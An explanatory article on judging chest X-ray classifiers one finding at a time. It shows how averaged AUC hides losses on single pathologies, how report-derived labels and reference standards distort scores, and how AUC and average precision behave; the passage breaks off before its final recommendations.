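# Judging chest X-ray AI finding by finding: how a higher average AUC can hide losses on individual pathologies

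## What a chest X-ray classifier reports and how it is scored

A chest X-ray classifier is a program that scores a digital chest radiograph for each finding on a fixed list. A finding is one abnormality or object that can show on the image, such as fluid around a lung, a broken rib or a pacemaker. Chest radiography is the most common imaging examination in the world (*CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), and radiologists are scarce in many places, so developers have worked for years on automating parts of the reading. They usually compare their programs by average AUC. The AUC for a finding measures how well the scores separate images with that finding from images without it, and the average is taken over all findings. It can rise while performance on a single finding, perhaps a dangerous one, falls.

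### The image and six of its findings

In a frontal chest X-ray, the beam crosses the chest from back to front (posteroanterior, or PA) or from front to back (anteroposterior, or AP), and a detector records how much of it gets through. Air lets most of the beam pass and looks dark, while bone and the heart stop more of it and look pale. Everything along the beam's path lands on the same spot of the image, so the ribs, collarbones, blood vessels, heart and diaphragm overlap parts of the lungs, and a small abnormality behind one of them may show only as a slight change of grey. Some researchers have tried removing the bone shadows before classification, as in *Context Learning for Bone Shadow Exclusion in CheXNet Accuracy Improvement* (2020). *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require a side view, though its program and the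 radiologists it was compared with had only frontal images.

The small size of many abnormalities adds to the difficulty. A chest X-ray typically measures about 2,000 by 3,000 pixels, and the abnormal region is often a very small part of it, according to *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017). The CheXNet team shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels, which reduces a nodule 60 pixels across to five or six. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) warn in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* that such shrinking can obscure nodules.

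Six findings come up repeatedly in what follows:

- Pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which lets the lung collapse. The usual sign is a thin line at the lung's edge with no lung markings beyond it. A large one is an emergency.
- Pleural effusion is fluid in that same space. When the patient stands, it pools at the bottom with a curved upper edge. When the patient lies down, it spreads into a haze over that side of the chest.
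- A nodule is a rounded spot up to 3 cm across (radiologists call a larger one a mass). Many are harmless and some are early cancers.
- Consolidation is a patch of lung whose air spaces have filled with fluid, pus or other material. Pneumonia is a common cause.
- Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart. The AP view magnifies the heart's outline, so a normal heart can look enlarged on it.
- Fracture usually means a broken rib or collarbone, and the break may be a hairline among many crossing ribs.

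These terms come from a shared vocabulary published by the Fleischner Society, a body of chest imaging specialists. The current edition is Bankier (2024), *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging*. Some labels in the public datasets are not findings in the glossary's sense. Pneumonia, for example, is a diagnosis, which also depends on symptoms, examination and laboratory tests. In *PadChest* (2019), Bustos, Salinas and colleagues therefore separate findings from diagnoses, and they doubt that any program could match doctors on diagnoses from the image alone. Irvin and colleagues knew of this problem but included pneumonia to capture images that suggested infection.

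### From one image to a list of scores

An ordinary image classifier picks one answer from several, but a patient can have an effusion, an enlarged heart and a broken rib at once, so a multi-label classifier scores each finding separately. The first version of CheXNet, a convolutional neural network (a program that builds up large visual patterns from small ones), had a single output for pneumonia. To cover 14 labels, Rajpurkar and colleagues replaced the last layer with one that has 14 outputs and passed each output through a sigmoid, a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. In training, they added up 14 separate penalties, one per label. The scores need not sum to 1, so an image might get 0.91 for effusion, 0.64 for cardiomegaly and 0.03 for fracture.

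Findings tend to occur together, and some designs exploit this. In *Learning to diagnose from scratch by exploiting dependencies among labels*, Yao, Poblenz and colleagues (2017) give the example of a failing heart, which is often enlarged and often causes fluid in the lungs. They built a classifier that predicts the labels in sequence, with each prediction feeding into the next. They also worried that such a classifier could rely too heavily on which findings usually occur together.

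To turn scores into a report, the program marks a finding as present when its score is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 for every finding, the report for the image above would list effusion and cardiomegaly. Each finding can have its own threshold. Lowering a threshold catches more true cases but also causes more false alarms.

### The public datasets

Five public collections supply much of the training and test material in this field:

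- ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health, has 112,120 frontal images and 14 labels, which Wang and colleagues extracted from radiologists' reports with text-mining software.
- CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital, has 224,316 images and 14 labels. A rule-based program took the training labels from reports, while five radiologists labelled the 500 test studies from the images by majority vote.
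- MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital's emergency patients, has 377,110 images and 14 labels, which Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, produced by running two text programs on the reports.
- PadChest, from a hospital in Alicante, Spain, has 160,868 images and labels for 174 findings and 19 diagnoses. Physicians labelled 27% of the reports by hand and a neural network labelled the rest.
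- VinDr-CXR, from two hospitals in Hanoi, has 18,000 images and 28 labels. Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2020) describe in *VinDr-CXR* how 17 radiologists made them, with three readers for each training image and a consensus of five for each test image.

Most of these labels therefore reflect the contents of a report, with errors introduced by the software that read it. The collections also differ widely in prevalence, the share of images in a group that have a given finding. The table shows prevalence as a percentage for all of ChestX-ray14 and for the training sets of the other collections.

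| Finding | ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 4.7 | 9.2 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| Pleural effusion | 11.9 | 40.3 | 23.3 | 4.2 |
| Nodule (or nearest label) | 5.6 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Consolidation | 4.2 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Cardiomegaly | 2.5 | 12.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 |
| Fracture | no label | 3.9 | 1.7 | 0.3 (ribs) |

Pneumothorax is more than twenty times as common in CheXpert as in VinDr-CXR, whose 3,000 test images include only 18 cases. Such differences arise partly because the datasets cover different patients and partly because they label findings differently. For example, the closest label to nodule is "lung lesion" in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and "nodule/mass" in VinDr-CXR.

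### Scoring one finding

Seven invented images are enough to illustrate every measure. A program gives scores of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.35 to the three that show a pneumothorax, and 0.70, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 to the four that don't.

At a threshold of 0.5, the program flags three images, those at 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of images with the finding that are flagged, here 2 of 3, or 67%. Specificity is the share of images without the finding that are not flagged, here 3 of 4, or 75%. Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flagged images that have the finding, here 2 of 3, or 67%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises sensitivity to 100%, but specificity drops to 50% and positive predictive value to 60%.

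Positive predictive value also depends on prevalence. Suppose a program has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for pneumothorax, and a hospital runs it on 10,000 images. If 4% of the images show the finding, roughly as in MIMIC-CXR, the program flags 360 true cases and 960 false ones, so 27% of its alerts are correct. If 0.4% show it, as in VinDr-CXR, the program flags 36 true cases and 996 false ones, so 3.5% are correct.

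The AUC does away with the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its full name is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the curve that plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from high to low. For a small set one can compute it by counting pairs. Three positives and four negatives make 12 pairs:

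| Positive image | Negatives it outscores | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 4 |
| 0.60 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 3 |
| 0.35 | 0.20, 0.10 | 2 |

Nine of the 12 pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 9/12, or 0.75. A tie would count as half a pair. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it at 0.75, but at a threshold of 0.5 the program would then report no pneumothorax.

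Average precision (AP) summarises the curve that plots precision against recall. It is the mean of the precision values at each positive image when the images are ranked from highest score to lowest. In the example, the positives rank 1st, 3rd and 5th, with precisions of 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, so the AP is 0.76. If the set contained ten copies of each negative image, the finding would be rarer. The AUC would stay at 0.75, because the proportion of correct pairs would not change, but the AP would fall to 0.43. On the CheXpert test set, the model of Irvin and colleagues had an AUC of at least 0.9 for consolidation but an AP of 0.44.

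### Averaging over findings

The macro average, or mean AUC, is the sum of the AUCs of all findings divided by the number of findings. Every finding counts equally, no matter how common or dangerous it is. With 14 findings, a fall of 0.10 in the AUC for pneumothorax lowers the mean by only 0.007. Gains of 0.01 on each of the other 13 findings raise it by 0.009, so the mean still goes up.

Results in the founding paper of the field already show how much an average can conceal. Wang and colleagues tried several network designs on the eight labels of ChestX-ray8, the first version of their dataset. They printed no means, but the AUCs of two designs, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, average out almost exactly equal:

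| Finding | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 0.6458 | 0.6307 | −0.0151 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.6925 | 0.7056 | +0.0131 |
| Effusion | 0.6642 | 0.6876 | +0.0234 |
| Infiltration (ill-defined shadowing) | 0.6041 | 0.6088 | +0.0047 |
| Mass | 0.5644 | 0.5363 | −0.0281 |
| Nodule | 0.6487 | 0.5579 | −0.0908 |
| Pneumonia | 0.5493 | 0.5990 | +0.0497 |
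| Pneumothorax | 0.7425 | 0.7824 | +0.0399 |
| Mean | 0.6389 | 0.6385 | −0.0004 |

The models have similar mean AUCs, but GoogLeNet is barely better than chance at detecting nodules. Roughly 400 test images included a nodule, so the 0.09 gap between the models' nodule AUCs is unlikely to be due to luck.

The same team later enlarged the dataset to ChestX-ray14 and updated the labels. Over the eight original findings, the mean AUC of their best design rose from 0.696 to 0.719, while its AUC for nodule fell from 0.716 to 0.669. They described the two sets of results as equivalent overall. This is not a clean comparison of two models, because the labels and test images also changed, but it shows that the mean AUC could rise while the AUC for one finding fell even in the first benchmark.

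A micro average pools every image-label pair into one list, so that 100 images with 14 labels become 1,400 items, and computes a single score on the list. Common findings supply most of the positives and dominate the result. A micro-averaged AUC also compares one patient's effusion score with another's fracture score. Suppose that 40 of 100 images show an effusion and 4 show a fracture, and that a useless program gives every image 0.40 for effusion and 0.04 for fracture. Its AUC is 0.5 on each finding, so its macro average is also 0.5, but its micro average is 0.76 because effusions are more common and get the higher score. A paper that reports an "average AUC" should therefore state whether the average is macro or micro.

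### How the mean AUC became the headline number

Wang and colleagues' benchmark tables listed one AUC per finding but no average. Yao and colleagues added the average a few months later and reported 0.798, up from 0.738 for the earlier benchmark. AUC rose for 13 of the 14 findings and fell for fibrosis (scarring of the lung) from 0.769 to 0.767, a difference too small to mean much. CheXNet followed within weeks, again with 14 AUCs and no average. Those AUCs average 0.841 and range from 0.73 for infiltration to 0.94 for emphysema.

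For CheXpert, Irvin and colleagues picked five findings for their clinical importance and prevalence (atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion) and used the average AUC over the five to decide which saved versions of a model to keep. The competition's public leaderboard, on Stanford ML Group's *What is CheXpert?* page, ordered its 208 ranks by a single AUC column. Pneumothorax, lung lesion and fracture were among the dataset's 14 labels but not among the five, so a model could lose all ability to detect them without dropping in rank. The top seventeen ranks were within 0.004 of each other. Stanford's baseline averaged 0.907, with an AUC of 0.97 for effusion and 0.85 for atelectasis.

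Researchers began designing models to achieve a high AUC. *Interpreting Chest X-rays via CNNs that Exploit Hierarchical Disease Dependencies* (2020) claimed the state of the art based on a mean AUC of 0.930. *Large-scale Robust Deep AUC Maximization* (2020) maximised AUC directly during training, which earned first place with a score of 0.9305.

For the 2023 CXR-LT challenge, Holste, Zhou and colleagues extended the MIMIC-CXR labels to 26, many of them rare (*Towards long-tailed, multi-label disease classification from chest X-ray*, 2023). They ranked teams by the macro average of AP instead of the usual mean AUC, because AUC can look inflated when positives are few, and used mean AUC only to break ties. A macro average of AP can still hide large differences between findings. The winning team's average included an AP of 0.843 for pleural effusion and 0.034 for lung lesion. The challenge has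 since grown to 40 labels, according to *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025), so each label now contributes even less to the mean.

Newer systems are often foundation models, large networks that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. In *Chest X-ray Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also compare these models by their performance on common datasets. *Learning Sparse Label Couplings for Multilabel Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2025) still gives a single figure as its main result, a macro-AUC of 0.926030.

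## Checking what counts as the truth for each finding

Splitting the mean into separate AUCs helps only if each AUC is calculated from accurate labels. An AUC for pneumothorax compares images that show a pneumothorax with images that don't, so somebody first has to decide which images show one. The basis for that decision, called the reference standard, may be the text of a report, the votes of a panel of radiologists or a CT scan. Errors in the reference standard change the AUC more for some findings than for others.

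Let p be the share of images labelled positive that truly show the finding, and q the share of images labelled negative that also show it. If the labelling errors are random, a model with a true AUC of A will appear to have

measured AUC = 0.5 + (p − q)(A − 0.5)

When both labels in a pair are right, the model ranks the image labeled positive higher with probability A, its true AUC. When one label is wrong, both images belong to the same group, so the probability is 0.5. When both are wrong, it is 1 − A. Suppose a model has a true AUC of 0.95 on each of two findings, and 1% of the negative labels are wrong for both (q = 0.01). If 90% of the positive labels are right for one finding and 40% for the other, the measured AUCs are 0.90 and 0.68.

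Real label errors are not random, so a model trained on the same kind of labels as the test set can learn those errors and outscore a model that classifies the images correctly.

### From report to label

Most labels in public datasets come from software that extracts them from radiology reports. A report usually has a Findings section, which describes the image, and an Impression, which gives the radiologist's conclusion. Given a report containing "Small left effusion. Cannot exclude pneumonia. No pneumothorax," the software should return positive for effusion, uncertain for pneumonia, negative for pneumothorax and blank for fracture. It does this in several steps, each of which can introduce errors.

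The developers first choose which section of the report to use. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), radiologists separately labeled the Findings and Impression sections of 735 MIMIC-CXR reports. They marked cardiomegaly as positive in 188 Findings sections but only 101 Impressions. Agreement between the two sections, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.20 for atelectasis, 0.33 for pleural effusion and 0.45 for consolidation.

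The program then searches the chosen text for phrases on a list. Vague terms make this unreliable, because one radiologist may write "infiltration" where another writes "opacity" or "consolidation". Rafferty and colleagues excluded the infiltration label in ChestX-ray14 and the "opacidad" label in PadChest from their experiments because they were ambiguous. CheXNet also had its lowest AUC on infiltration, but we can't tell from the AUC alone how much of that is due to the model and how much to the vague term.

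The program classifies each phrase as affirming, denying or hedging the finding. Denials are common because radiologists list what they have ruled out. Rafferty and colleagues print a MIMIC-CXR report on a lymphoma patient with a fever. The report concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", yet the program labelled the study positive for pneumonia.

Findings that the radiologist never mentioned come out blank, and developers usually count blanks as negative. How much this matters depends on the finding, as the counts from the 735 Findings sections show:

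| Finding | Affirmed | Hedged | Denied | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 23 | 10 | 335 | 367 |
| Pleural effusion | 182 | 31 | 243 | 279 |
| Consolidation | 37 | 23 | 109 | 566 |
| Cardiomegaly | 188 | 83 | 69 | 395 |
| Fracture | 41 | 6 | 48 | 640 |
| Lung lesion | 41 | 9 | 10 | 675 |
| Atelectasis | 179 | 30 | 5 | 521 |

Nearly half of the negative labels for pneumothorax come from reports that explicitly rule it out, while almost all of those for atelectasis come from reports that don't mention it. A radiologist may not mention a finding because the lung looks normal, because the abnormality is too minor, or because the X-ray was ordered to answer a different question. In a second set of 650 studies from Cambridge, Fytas and colleagues compared reports with labels that radiologists made from the images. Of the 165 images that the radiologists labelled as showing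 atelectasis, 123 had no positive label from the report.

Finally, the program copies the labels to every image in the study. If an effusion shows only on the side view, the frontal image still gets a positive label.

### Uncertain labels

Hedged wording leaves a third category, which most classifiers can't use directly. One policy counts uncertain labels as positive ("U-Ones") and another counts them as negative ("U-Zeros"). Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, tried both on ReXGradient-160K, a public collection of chest X-rays with reports. A labelling program called CheXbert extracted five findings from the reports. Their 1,349 test studies contained these numbers of positives:

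| Finding | Positives under U-Ones | Positives under U-Zeros | Share of U-Ones positives that were uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | 45 | 20 | 56% |
| Atelectasis | 144 | 88 | 39% |
| Cardiomegaly | 133 | 99 | 26% |
| Consolidation | 36 | 30 | 17% |
| Pleural effusion | 66 | 60 | 9% |

The policy hardly affects effusion, but it more than doubles the number of edema cases. The mean AUC does not reflect this difference. For a model with two images per study, it was 0.694 under U-Ones and 0.700 under U-Zeros. Mean AP fell from 0.131 to 0.096, as expected when positives become rarer.

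Another policy is to discard uncertain cases. In *Ran Score* (2026), six radiologists labelled 450 reports, with at least four votes needed for a label. The study excluded uncertain cases because doubt in practice leads to further tests rather than a conclusion. That is reasonable for testing software that reads reports. In a test of an image classifier, however, it removes many of the hardest images, which a hospital cannot discard, and probably raises the AUC. Rafferty and colleagues prefer to keep uncertainty as its own category. At a minimum, a developer should state the policy for each finding and give results under both U-Ones and U-Zeros wherever the choice between them substantially changes the number of positives.

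### Radiologists check the public labels

Rafferty and colleagues asked two radiologists to review 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, 20 for each of six labels. The table gives the percentage of labels that each radiologist accepted.

| Label | MIMIC-CXR (first, second radiologist) | CheXpert (first, second radiologist) |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85, 80 | 85, 75 |
| Cardiomegaly | 80, 95 | 50, 65 |
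| Pleural effusion | 55, 70 | 70, 65 |
| Pneumonia | 45, 40 | 35, 15 |
| Pneumothorax | 30, 40 | 20, 40 |
| Lung lesion (treated as lung cancer) | 15, 30 | 30, 40 |

These are estimates of p in the formula above, and they differ between findings about as much as the 0.9 and 0.4 in the example. They are rough, since with 20 images an acceptance rate of 30% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 52%. The audit also provides little information about q, because the radiologists reviewed only 20 images with no positive label from each dataset.

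Some of the disputed labels may be correct. The radiologists disagreed with each other on 47 of the 240 images, and on 40 of those, one accepted the label while the other saw nothing abnormal or couldn't make out the finding. But extraction errors seem to explain most of the disputes. At least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 CheXpert images, and for 64 of those, the original report supported the radiologist's reading.

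### The same models against image labels and report labels

Even if software read every denial correctly, a report still wouldn't be equivalent to an image, because the radiologist who wrote it knew the patient's history and may have had earlier scans. Fytas and colleagues tested how much this matters by scoring the same models against labels from reports and labels from images.

For the 650 Cambridge studies, two consultant radiologists labelled the images without seeing the report or history, and a senior radiologist resolved their disagreements. The same two consultants labelled the reports without seeing the images. For the 735 MIMIC-CXR studies, two radiologists labelled the images, and a finding counted as positive if either of them marked it. The team ran 34 models on the Cambridge images and 26 on the MIMIC-CXR images. Their main analysis covers only the four findings with at least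 50 positives. One of these is lung opacity, a broad term for any abnormally pale area of lung. The table shows the AUC averaged over all models, as a range where the two sets of report labels gave different results.

| Finding | MIMIC-CXR: images | MIMIC-CXR: Impression | MIMIC-CXR: Findings section | Cambridge: images | Cambridge: reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65–0.68 |
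| Consolidation | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Lung opacity | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.78–0.80 |
| Macro average | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

When the same models were scored against report labels instead of image labels, their macro average on MIMIC-CXR fell from 0.71 to 0.65 for the Impression and 0.64 for the Findings section. The drop for lung opacity was 0.10 to 0.12, about three times the drop for atelectasis. On the Cambridge images, atelectasis scored slightly higher against one set of report labels than against image labels, even though the macro average fell.

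The models stayed in broadly the same order when the reference changed. Across all models on the Cambridge images, the rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders) was 0.96 for pleural effusion, 0.88 to 0.89 for consolidation and 0.80 to 0.87 for atelectasis. For the macro average it was 0.96 to 0.97, so the average looked more stable than most of the findings in it.

The top places did change between report labels and image labels. The model that ranked first for atelectasis against report labels ranked ninth against image labels. For consolidation, a classifier trained on CheXpert ranked first against image labels, with an AUC of 0.90, but thirteenth against report labels, with 0.77. All the models that overtook it had extra training on labels from Cambridge reports, so they may have learned the hospital's reporting habits. Some of the changes in rank are probably noise,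 however. The two leading models for atelectasis against image labels had AUCs of 0.77 and 0.73, with overlapping confidence intervals.

Image labels are not always better than report labels. The two consultants agreed closely when labelling reports (kappa 0.80 to 0.94) but much less when labelling images (0.67 for effusion, 0.47 for consolidation and 0.15 for atelectasis). One marked atelectasis on 44 images and the other on 165. The final labels have exactly the same totals of positive, uncertain and negative images as the second consultant's labels, so the reference labels for atelectasis may largely be one person's opinion. The senior radiologist attributed many of the disagreements to missing patient history. Consolidation, for example, can be hard to tell from other opacities without knowing whether the patient has an infection.

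Fytas and colleagues therefore recommend choosing labels by purpose, with image labels for testing whether a model detects what is visible and report labels for testing whether it matches the radiologist's interpretation in context. Pneumothorax, nodules and fractures were too rare to analyse (the final Cambridge labels include four cases of pneumothorax), so the results give no direct evidence about these findings.

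### Giving a model the report

Shahid and Iqbal show what a report-derived label measures by deliberately letting classifiers cheat. They trained classifiers on different parts of 15,000 examinations, including the report from which CheXbert had extracted the labels. They also used the Indication, a short note on why the doctor ordered the X-ray, which is written before anyone interprets the image.

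| Input | Macro AUC over five findings |
|---|---|
| One image | 0.643 |
| Two images | 0.694 |
| Indication | 0.749 |
| Two images and Indication | 0.780 |
| Full report | 0.979 |
| Full report without the findings' names and synonyms | 0.973 |
| Two images and full report | 0.953 |

With the full report as input, the model's AUCs for the five findings ranged from 0.956 to 0.997. These would be extraordinary for an image classifier, but here they show only that the model recovered the labels from the text used to produce them. The labels record what the radiologist wrote, as CheXbert interpreted it, not whether the patient had the disease. Deleting the obvious words did little to prevent this, because descriptions of location, severity and change over time still revealed the labels. Adding the images made the score worse.

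The result for the Indication is more troubling, because a model could legitimately use that text. The Indication alone predicted the labels better than two images did. The comparison is unfair to the images, since the image network was trained on everyday photographs and not on X-rays. Even so, the labels clearly depend in part on who the patient is and why they came. For example, patients whose notes mention heart failure are more likely to have edema and effusion. Anyone assessing a model that takes text should therefore check when the text was written and how the model scores without it.

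### Panel or CT

A stronger reference needs either several radiologists or a better scan. CT removes the overlap of ribs, heart and lung, so it shows small nodules, thin layers of air and fine fractures that an X-ray can't. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) used same-day CT to check X-ray reports from both AI models and radiologists, one finding at a time. It defined cardiomegaly on CT as a heart wider than half the chest and counted nodules from 4 mm. Nodules that small are usually invisible on an X-ray, so even a perfect reader would miss many of them. Scoring the radiologists against the same CTs therefore gives a realistic baseline for the AI models.

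A panel that reads the X-ray has the opposite weakness, because it tends to miss the same findings as the model. Suppose that CT shows a nodule in each of 100 patients, and 40 of the nodules are invisible on the X-ray. Radiologists who have the CT beside them can point out the other 60 on the X-ray, but a panel without the CT marks only 45. The model flags 42 of those 45 and three of the 15 that the panel missed.

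| Reference | Nodules counted | Flagged by the model | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel reading the X-ray alone | 45 | 42 | 93% |
| CT-confirmed and visible on the X-ray | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| CT alone | 100 | 45 | 45% |

The panel would also count the three extra nodules as false alarms.

The middle row is the usual compromise. It doesn't penalize the model for missing invisible disease, but it does count what the panel overlooked. However, radiologists who know where a nodule is are more likely to judge it visible, and different radiologists will apply different standards. A developer who uses a strict standard keeps only the obvious cases, which inflates the sensitivity. The evaluator must also decide what to do with the 40 invisible nodules. Counting them as negative makes any correct alert on them a false alarm, while leaving them out makes the test easier than practice. The radiologists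 judging visibility should therefore not see the model's output, and the developer should also publish the CT-only sensitivity.

Using CT also limits the test to patients who had one. Doctors order CTs for patients who are sicker or harder to diagnose, so the results may not carry over to routine X-rays. Air and fluid can also increase or drain away between the X-ray and the CT, even on the same day. Someone still has to read the CT, and in the 2025 comparison a single radiologist reviewed each one.

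### Which reference suits which finding

| Finding | Suitable reference | Reason | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Panel reading full-resolution images, plus CT taken within hours where available | Radiologists accepted only 20–40% of the public labels they checked | The amount of air changes quickly, and a chest drain may give the case away |
| Pleural effusion | Panel; report labels are tolerable for a rough ranking of models | Image and report labels agree best here | Small effusions may show only on CT or a side view |
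| Nodule | CT, with separate results for nodules visible on the X-ray | Ribs and vessels hide nodules from model and panel alike | Results depend on the minimum size and on who gets a CT |
| Consolidation | Panel with access to the history, plus CT where available | Image and report labels agree poorly | Readers differ on where opacity ends and consolidation begins |
| Cardiomegaly | Measured heart width on a PA image, or CT | In Cambridge, one consultant marked 153 hearts as enlarged and the other 21 | AP images magnify the heart |
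| Fracture | CT, or a panel that can see later images | Reports seldom mention fractures, so most negatives are silence | Old and new fractures need separate labels |
| Atelectasis | Panel of at least three, with CT for disputed cases | Two consultants barely agreed beyond chance | Reports often omit it |
| Pneumonia | Clinical diagnosis from symptoms, laboratory tests and imaging | It is a diagnosis and not a visible finding | Part of the evidence is not in the image |

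## Choosing measures and alert thresholds for each finding

Even with good labels, an AUC doesn't show what fraction of a model's alerts will be correct. That depends on the threshold and on how common the finding is, and neither affects the AUC.

### When most alerts are false

Suppose that 1% of a hospital's X-rays show a pneumothorax, and that a program detects it with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Of 1,000 images, 10 show a pneumothorax, and the program flags 9 of them. It also flags 99 of the other 990, so only 9 of its 108 alerts (8%) are right. Its AUC would still look excellent, at about 0.965 if the scores of positive and negative images follow two bell curves of equal width.

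Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more cases. Under the same bell curves, if the threshold is raised until half of the alerts are correct, the program catches only 5 of the 10 cases and gives 5 false alarms.

A hospital can work out the precision for its own patients:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

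### AUC and AP for the same findings

Unlike AUC, average precision (AP) depends on prevalence, so the same model can look very different on the two measures. *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* lists both for all 26 findings of the CXR-LT 2023 benchmark. It groups the findings by frequency into head (over 10% of images), body (1–10%) and tail (under 1%). The table shows a selection of findings, with the mean for each whole group.

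| Group | Finding | AUC | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Pleural effusion | 0.951 | 0.885 |
| Head | Cardiomegaly | 0.843 | 0.700 |
| Head | Atelectasis | 0.849 | 0.657 |
| **Head** | **Mean of 8 findings** | **0.920** | **0.786** |
| Body | Pneumothorax | 0.971 | 0.883 |
| Body | Fracture | 0.941 | 0.681 |
| Body | Consolidation | 0.888 | 0.499 |
| Body | Nodule | 0.876 | 0.388 |
| Body | Calcification of the aorta | 0.930 | 0.217 |
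| **Body** | **Mean of 10 findings** | **0.911** | **0.550** |
| Tail | Subcutaneous emphysema (air under the skin) | 0.992 | 0.653 |
| Tail | Tortuous aorta | 0.876 | 0.165 |
| Tail | Pleural thickening | 0.891 | 0.151 |
| Tail | "Pleural Other" | 0.914 | 0.054 |
| **Tail** | **Mean of 8 findings** | **0.943** | **0.408** |

The model's AUC is higher on tail findings than on head findings, but its AP is about half as high. "Pleural Other", a catch-all label, has a higher AUC than atelectasis but about a twelfth of its AP.

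Rarity alone could make the AP of tail findings as low as it is, though the paper treats the low AP as a sign that these findings are harder to learn. If scores are bell-shaped, a model with an AUC of 0.943 has an AP of about 0.84 when 20% of the images show the finding and about 0.27 when 0.5% do. A model that ranks images at random has an AP equal to the finding's prevalence (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*). The prevalence of "Pleural Other" is below 0.01, so an AP of 0.054 is more than five times what chance would give, even though most alerts would be false.

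These scores also depend on the doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray and the patient's vital signs, which the model uses along with the images. Adding the text and vital signs raised its mean AUC from 0.859 to 0.916 and its mean AP from 0.392 to 0.576.

### The dispute over AP

Many researchers prefer AP when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier point out that the ROC curve plots only sensitivity and specificity, which do not reveal the loss of precision. The CXR-LT challenge organisers follow this reasoning. *CXR-LT 2024* (2025) describes AUC as "heavily inflated" when classes are imbalanced, and Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, warn that the many negative images can make AUC misleading.

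Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) dispute that class imbalance inflates AUC in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on sets of 10,000 items in which 50%, 10% or 1% were positive. Each classifier's AUC stayed the same at every prevalence, while its average precision (AP) changed drastically. AP still varied with prevalence after they subtracted the chance level or divided by it.

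The seven invented images from the first section show what changes each measure. The three with a pneumothorax have scores of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.35, and the four without have scores of 0.70, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10.

| Change | AUC | AP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Add four negative images that all score 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Swap the scores 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Swap the scores 0.40 and 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

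Including ten copies of each negative image, as in the first section, lowers the AP but doesn't change the AUC, so the rarity of a finding does not inflate the AUC. Adding easy negatives does inflate it, without changing the AP, as Richardson and colleagues also observed with real antibody data. A developer could therefore raise a chest X-ray model's AUC by padding the test set with images of obviously healthy lungs.

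The two swaps illustrate a theorem from *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Each swap corrects the order of two neighbouring images, which raises the AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking but raises the AP more near the top. McDermott and colleagues argue that this favours patient groups in which the finding is common, because their images tend to get the highest scores. They prove that if one group's prevalence is low enough, and the model is calibrated for that group, the correction that most improves the AP will almost certainly be within the other group.

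They also simulated the effect, with 5% positives in one group and 1% in the other. Repeatedly choosing the change that most improved AP helped mainly the group with more positives, and in one version of the simulation the other group's AUC fell. Choosing by AUC improved both groups about equally. The evidence from real data is weaker and comes from four public datasets of tabular records, not images. Results on those datasets were mixed when the groups had similar prevalence, but the bias grew as the gap in prevalence widened.

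The groups in the theorem are groups of patients, not findings. Pneumothorax is probably more common in intensive care than in outpatient clinics, so choosing a model by its pneumothorax AP could favour one that improves mainly on intensive care patients. The theorem does not imply that a macro average neglects rare findings, because a macro average computes AP separately for each finding. A micro average can neglect them because it pools the findings.

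The recommendations differ accordingly:

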